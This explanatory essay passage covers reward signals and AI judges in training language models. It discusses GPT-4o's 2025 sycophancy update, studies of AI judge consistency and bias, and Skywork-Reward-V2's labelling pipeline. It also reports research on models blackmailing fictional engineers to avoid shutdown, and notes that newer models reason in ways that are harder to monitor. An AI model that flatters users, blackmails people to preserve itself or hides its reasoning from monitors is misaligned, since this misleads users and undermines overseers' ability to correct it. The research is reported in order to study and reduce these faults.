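OpenAI ran into this kind of bias with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

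A small change in how much weight each reward signal gets can change which reply training reinforces. Suppose a frank reply gets 6 from the main signal and 5 from users' ratings, while a flattering reply gets 5 and 8. If users' ratings have 20% of the weight, the frank reply scores higher, 5.8 to 5.6. At 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, 5.9 to 5.7.

OpenAI's standard tests of the model generally looked good, but none of its pre-launch tests specifically measured flattery. A trial with a small number of users also went well. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that users preferred this version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The trial was a poor check on the new training signal because both measured what users liked.

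Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update.

The release was complete on Friday 25 April. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was also too flattering, and ChatGPT did not get a less validating default model until GPT-5 in August.

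OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future launches, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still finds users' ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But some users probably give a thumbs-down to replies that correctly tell them they are wrong.

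In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This could help if people tire of flattery, but it gives up much of the speed that makes users' labels attractive. A label based on satisfaction after three months takes three months to collect, and OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year.

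## Whether AI judges avoid the human problems

A developer that can't wait months for human labels can have an AI model judge the newest outputs within hours. Many copies can work at once without getting bored or handing the job to someone else. But AI judges can still be inconsistent, and if one model supplies all the labels, its mistakes can affect the whole campaign.

### The same question three times

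In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three publicly available models each judge the same items three times, with identical prompts and settings. In one task, the models decided whether a summary was faithful to a news article. In another, they read a user's conversations with two chatbots and picked the better one or declared a tie. The table shows each model's self-agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

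| Judge | Faithful summary? | Better chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of the chatbot comparisons, so two of its runs agreed at most 74% of the time on average. The people in the small ChatGPT study agreed with themselves 68% of the time after three days. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but the models' verdicts varied without any fatigue, change of mood or lapse of time to explain it. All three models are well behind today's best, which may be more consistent.

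Language models normally choose each word partly at random. Turning off this randomness makes a judge give the same labels each time, but it did not make the labels more accurate. On the summaries, the three models scored 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower than in an average run with the randomness on, a difference no larger than the usual variation between runs.

Taking the majority answer from three runs raised Qwen 3's accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful summaries, only from 79.4% to 80.6%. The majority would have reached about 89% if the mistakes had been independent from run to run, but Qwen 3 mostly made the same mistakes each time.

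Changing something that shouldn't matter is a more revealing check. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* reports that choices such as prompt wording or the model used for labelling shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points on tasks typical of business research. An AI judge's preferences can therefore depend on how the developer asks, as people's constructed preferences do. But the developer can test twenty wordings in an afternoon, much faster than with human raters.

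### Position, style and shared mistakes

The chatbot comparisons come from a test that Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023. They warned that AI judges may favour an answer because of its position, because it is longer or because the judge wrote it, although their evidence for the last was inconclusive.

Position bias is the easiest of these problems to deal with. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 20% of pairs. If the developer shuffles the order, those verdicts become random, and half of them, or 10% of all labels, are reversed. By the earlier formula, the developer can make up for this by collecting 1.6 times as many labels, which is affordable because AI labels are cheap.

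AI judges can also favour style over correctness, which shuffling doesn't fix. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports results for reward models, which are also AI judges, on pairs of answers that differ by a small error. One of the team's earlier models chose the correct answer 72% of the time when both answers had equally good style, but only 42% of the time, worse than chance, when the wrong answer had the better style. The team's new model scored 95% and 86.5%, so a bias this strong isn't inevitable. However, a much smaller model trained on the same data scored only 78% and 55%.

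Using several AI judges helps less than using several people, because the AI judges' mistakes are more alike. Kohli found that nine AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones, whereas ten human raters were equivalent to at least four. Nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones if the correlation between their errors is about 0.44, and at that correlation even a very large number of judges is equivalent to no more than 2.3 independent ones.

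One likely reason is that many AI judges have the same origins. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 highest-scoring reward models on the public RewardBench test used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. A panel drawn from that list would give a developer far fewer than 20 independent judgements.

### Fatigue, expertise and drift

An AI judge does not tire, even over a million comparisons. It can overlook material in the middle of a very long input, as a tired rater might when skimming, but the developer can often address this by splitting the input into shorter parts.

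AI judges vary more in expertise. Each item in JudgeBench pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to a difficult question. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-4o chose correctly 59.8% of the time overall and 50.6% of the time on knowledge questions, about as good as guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, reached 86.2%. When it reasoned for longer, its accuracy rose from 83% to 100% on coding but only from 63% to 67.5% on knowledge.

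These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones know and reason far more. Extra reasoning probably still helps more when a judge can work out the answer than when it has to know a fact. A search tool can supply many facts, but not the result of an experiment nobody has done, so the hardest research remains difficult for AI judges as well as for people.

Drift is easier to control in AI judges than in people. A developer can keep using the same version of a model it owns, and the model's standards will not change. If the developer switches versions, it can have both label the same million comparisons and see where they differ. Relabelling would cost $50,000 at five cents a label, the price that Liu, Zeng and colleagues assume in a worked example. Human raters would cost $3.3 million in wages.

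Developers switch AI judges because newer ones are better. The Skywork team replaced its weaker judges towards the end of its project, so different panels labelled different parts of the data. Keeping an old judge, however, makes over-optimisation more likely.

### Why agreement with people is a weak test

Researchers usually validate an AI judge by comparing its labels with human ones, which can favour a judge that copies human mistakes over a more accurate one. Suppose each item has two possible labels and the human labels are right 75% of the time. An AI judge that is right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to people's, will agree with the human labels on 70% of items (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). Another judge has learned to imitate the human labels, mistakes included, and agrees with them on 90% of items. If its departures from them are random, the same arithmetic makes it right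 only 70% of the time.

A developer who chooses the judge that agrees more with the raters will choose the worse one. Even a perfect judge would agree with these labels only 75% of the time, so any judge that agrees more often must share some of the raters' mistakes.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, make this criticism using ideas from the social sciences. Agreement with an established measure is good evidence only if that measure is sound. Their main example is SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings that researchers often use to test AI judges. Agreement among its crowd workers had a kappa of only 0.49. Agreement among its experts started at 0.41 and rose to 0.71 after a second round of rating.

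The AI judges also often had a different task from the human raters. SummEval's raters scored the fluency of individual sentences from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Of the later papers that Chehbouni and colleagues examined, one used a scale from 1 to 3 and a new definition of fluency, and another gave the AI no definition. Both had the AI judge summaries one or two at a time. A high correlation with the human scores would not show that the AI was measuring the same quality.

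Several other tests are more informative:

- Where answers have a known truth, as in JudgeBench, the developer can compare the judge with the truth instead of with people.
- The developer can alter one feature of an answer. If it damages the grammar and leaves the content alone, the fluency score should fall and the relevance score should stay the same. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges often mix up the two.
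- The developer can train a small model on the judge's labels and have specialists examine the result. This takes longer, but it tests what the labels are for.
- On matters of taste, the developer can check whether the judge predicts how people split. If 60% of people prefer the shorter reply, a judge that is 99% sure of it is wrong about people, even though it picked the majority's choice.

High average accuracy isn't enough either, because the errors may be concentrated in one subject. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of 100,000 comparisons, and all 5,000 mistakes are among the 6,000 comparisons about when to refuse a medical question. The judge is then wrong on five sixths of those comparisons, and a model trained on its labels will learn the wrong policy. Strategy researchers have the same worry about statistical conclusions drawn from AI labels, according to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation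 for Strategy Research*.

### A hundred thousand human labels and 26 million comparisons

Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models that Skywork AI released in July 2025, is one of the largest public attempts to combine human and AI labelling. The team gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the comparisons included prompts or answers written by AI, and many of the existing labels also came from AI.

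The first stage covered fewer than a million comparisons, in eight rounds:

1. AI models described each comparison, including the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, and what a rater should look for.
2. People checked a sample. They could use search engines and AI assistants, and had to search when checking facts, but they had to make the final decision themselves.
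3. AI judges labelled a larger set. Each prompt included up to eight similar comparisons that people had already labelled.
4. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones.
5. For each human label that the reward model got wrong, the team retrieved eight similar comparisons for the next round. If the reward model was right with 60% confidence it retrieved four, and with 90% confidence only one.

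This directs effort towards the comparisons that are hardest for the reward model to predict, whereas ordinary campaigns spend much of their effort on comparisons it can already predict.

No people took part in the second stage, which covered the remaining comparisons. The team trained another reward model on the human labels alone, then used it with the AI judges and the best reward model from the first stage to decide which existing labels to trust. The team kept 26 million comparisons. The reward model improved further when they also added the 14 million rejected comparisons with their labels reversed.

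Fewer than 20 people, including some of the researchers, did the human labelling. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At $0.10 to $0.70 each, these labels cost less than $100,000. They make up less than half a percent of the final training data.

To compare methods, the team relabelled its human-checked comparisons in four ways and measured agreement with the original labels.

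| Method | Objective tasks | Subjective tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation and similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The combined methods did best, but the comparison favours them. The people who made the original labels used AI tools and followed guidelines that an AI had drafted, so people working without tools were bound to differ more from those labels. The similar examples also came from the human-checked collection used as the answer key.

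The 93% is still reasonable evidence of accuracy on objective tasks, where raters could look up or test the answer. Subjective tasks may have no correct answer. The 84% shows that AI can learn to reproduce the preferences of a few trained people, which may differ from the public's.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the human labels mattered, because it tested the models on public benchmarks. After eight rounds, reward models trained on unfiltered data scored 72.2 on average. Filtering by AI without human guidance raised this to 74.2, and filtering with human guidance raised it to 79.0. When the team also added rejected comparisons with their labels reversed, the scores were 74.5 without human guidance and 83.0 with it.

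Human labels improved the reward model more when people had better tools. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved it by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when people also had the AI's notes on what to look for, and to 3.2 when they had search engines and AI assistants as well. The 0.4-point gain could be chance, since the three sets of comparisons used in this test had already differed by up to 0.6 points.

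One result weakens the case for human labels. When the team had all its AI judges vote directly on the benchmarks, the panel averaged 86.0, about the same as the main reward model that human labels had helped to train. The panel did better than the reward model on questions with a correct answer and slightly worse at predicting people's preferences. It included newer models than the team had used for most of the labelling, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues say they couldn't afford to run the strongest ones on everything. Some of the value of the human labels may have come from correcting AI judges that are now out of date.

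A score of 86 on the benchmarks is also little evidence of how the reward model treats requests on which people disagree. Most of the benchmarks' labels came from AI or automatic methods, and their pairs usually have a clear winner. The team prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons when choosing what people should check, and dropped any comparison that a rater couldn't decide. It acknowledges that the fixed guidelines may not fully capture minority preferences. The score is also little evidence of how the model handles languages other than English, which made up less than 5% of the data.

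Scoring a fixed set of answers also does not show what happens when a language model trains against the reward model. The team did train two small language models this way, and they beat versions trained with the team's older reward models, but AI judges graded those results too.

### Teaching reasons instead of collecting labels

Skywork's results also suggest that a developer may need far fewer labels than it can afford. Skywork's reward model, trained on about 290,000 carefully filtered comparisons, beat the previous best public reward model, which was nearly nine times its size. Adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons to the starting set brought almost no improvement.

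Anthropic has tried to go further by training its model Claude on explanations of good behaviour. In earlier tests, models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of training would stop this in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of their test scenarios.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 transcripts of it behaving well in similar scenarios, using an AI judge to remove any in which it misbehaved. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. Filtering with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well. They think this model, like Claude, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations, so it may have shared the fault it was supposed to help correct.

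Misbehaviour fell to about 3% when the transcripts also showed Claude explaining its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The researchers then tried conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Training on these reduced misbehaviour as much with one twenty-eighth of the data, even though Claude was no longer the one facing temptation. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of its behaviour, whereas training on scenarios like the test did not improve results on such audits.

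No one labelled the answers individually. Claude wrote the advice, then rewrote it after comparing it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. If these conversations were about as long as the earlier transcripts, there were around a thousand of them. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 170 hours, so experts could check every example instead of a sample.

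In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Other developers have had less success. In early results from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same on realistic tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. Some effects appeared on tests that closely resembled the documents, but they tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. OpenAI used different documents and a different model, so it is unclear which difference explains the weaker results.

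In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, Lindsey (2026) also cautions that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, since one of the methods that Kutasov and colleagues tested carried over badly and others well. They also worked mainly with smaller, older models and looked for a limited set of failures. A developer can't assume that a thousand good examples will be enough in settings it hasn't tested.

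Removing bad examples from training data does not reliably remove unwanted traits. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied such traits in Google's Gemini. They traced confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail largely to the model that had written the training answers. For certain small sets of prompts, having another model write the answers removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not. A person or AI judge checking the remaining answers one at a time could therefore miss a trait that the answers pass on together.

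### What people must still supply

People still have to write the principles. Claude's constitution is about 20,000 words long and plays a direct role in its training, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*. The wording can matter a great deal. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about a written specification before training them on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on the same examples could end up with different values if they had read about different specifications.

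Writing principles avoids some of the earlier obstacles. A small group can take its time, so fatigue matters less, and the developer knows everyone involved, so it can more easily prevent guessing and secret AI use. The principles don't go out of date each time the model changes, and each revision is dated and can be compared with the previous version.

AI judges make the problems of disagreement and shared error worse. If one of 10,000 raters misunderstands what "warm" means, that affects about one label in 10,000. The same mistake by the person who writes the AI judge's principle affects every label that depends on that principle, and those labels will be perfectly consistent with one another. Five people who write principles in the same office may also agree easily about questions that divide the public.

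A developer doesn't have to leave this work to five people. A 20,000-word constitution takes about 80 minutes to read, so 1,000 people from different countries could read all of it in a total of about 1,300 hours, or 2% of the time needed for a million comparisons. The company would still decide whose objections to accept.

Rubrics spread scarce expertise further than comparisons do. The 500 specialists in the earlier example could make 65,000 two-hour judgements a year. If a rubric takes four hours to write, they could write 32,500 a year, and an AI judge could use each one to score any number of answers. But a specialist who can't tell whether a piece of research is sound will struggle to write a rubric for it.

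People may not need to invent the remedies for faults that are easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and starting from the humans' ideas did not help the agents. The study used public benchmarks to determine which methods worked. People had chosen what those benchmarks measure, and an omission would have misled both the agents and the researchers.

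Somebody also has to audit the AI judges, and random checks are inefficient if the errors are concentrated in a few subjects. If the errors are in a subject that makes up 0.5% of comparisons, a random sample of 1,000 will include about five comparisons on that subject. Finding 100 would take about 20,000 checks, or about 1,300 hours at four minutes each. Sampling comparisons where different judges or wordings disagree would be quicker, but it would miss the mistakes that all the judges share.

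Auditors may also have to inspect the models' internal activity. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic is therefore putting more effort into such inspections. Few people outside the developers have both the access and the skill to do them, so the companies would largely be auditing themselves.

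Disputed cases are the largest task left for human judges. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* advises against relying on AI labels where experts disagree for good reasons, where a judgement depends on culture, or where someone must be accountable for a decision about a person. If 15% of a million comparisons are like this, and the developer wants five human labels on each to see how opinions split, it needs 750,000 labels. At four minutes each, these would take 50,000 hours, three quarters of the time needed to label all one million comparisons once.

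Human labels would also be least reliable on these comparisons, as they were on the pathologists' borderline biopsies. Raters who see only borderline cases will find the work harder than raters who also see easy ones. A developer could reduce the load by having separate groups write principles independently, then running an AI judge on each version. People would still need to settle the comparisons where the judge picks different winners under different versions, and the developer would have to choose who those people are.
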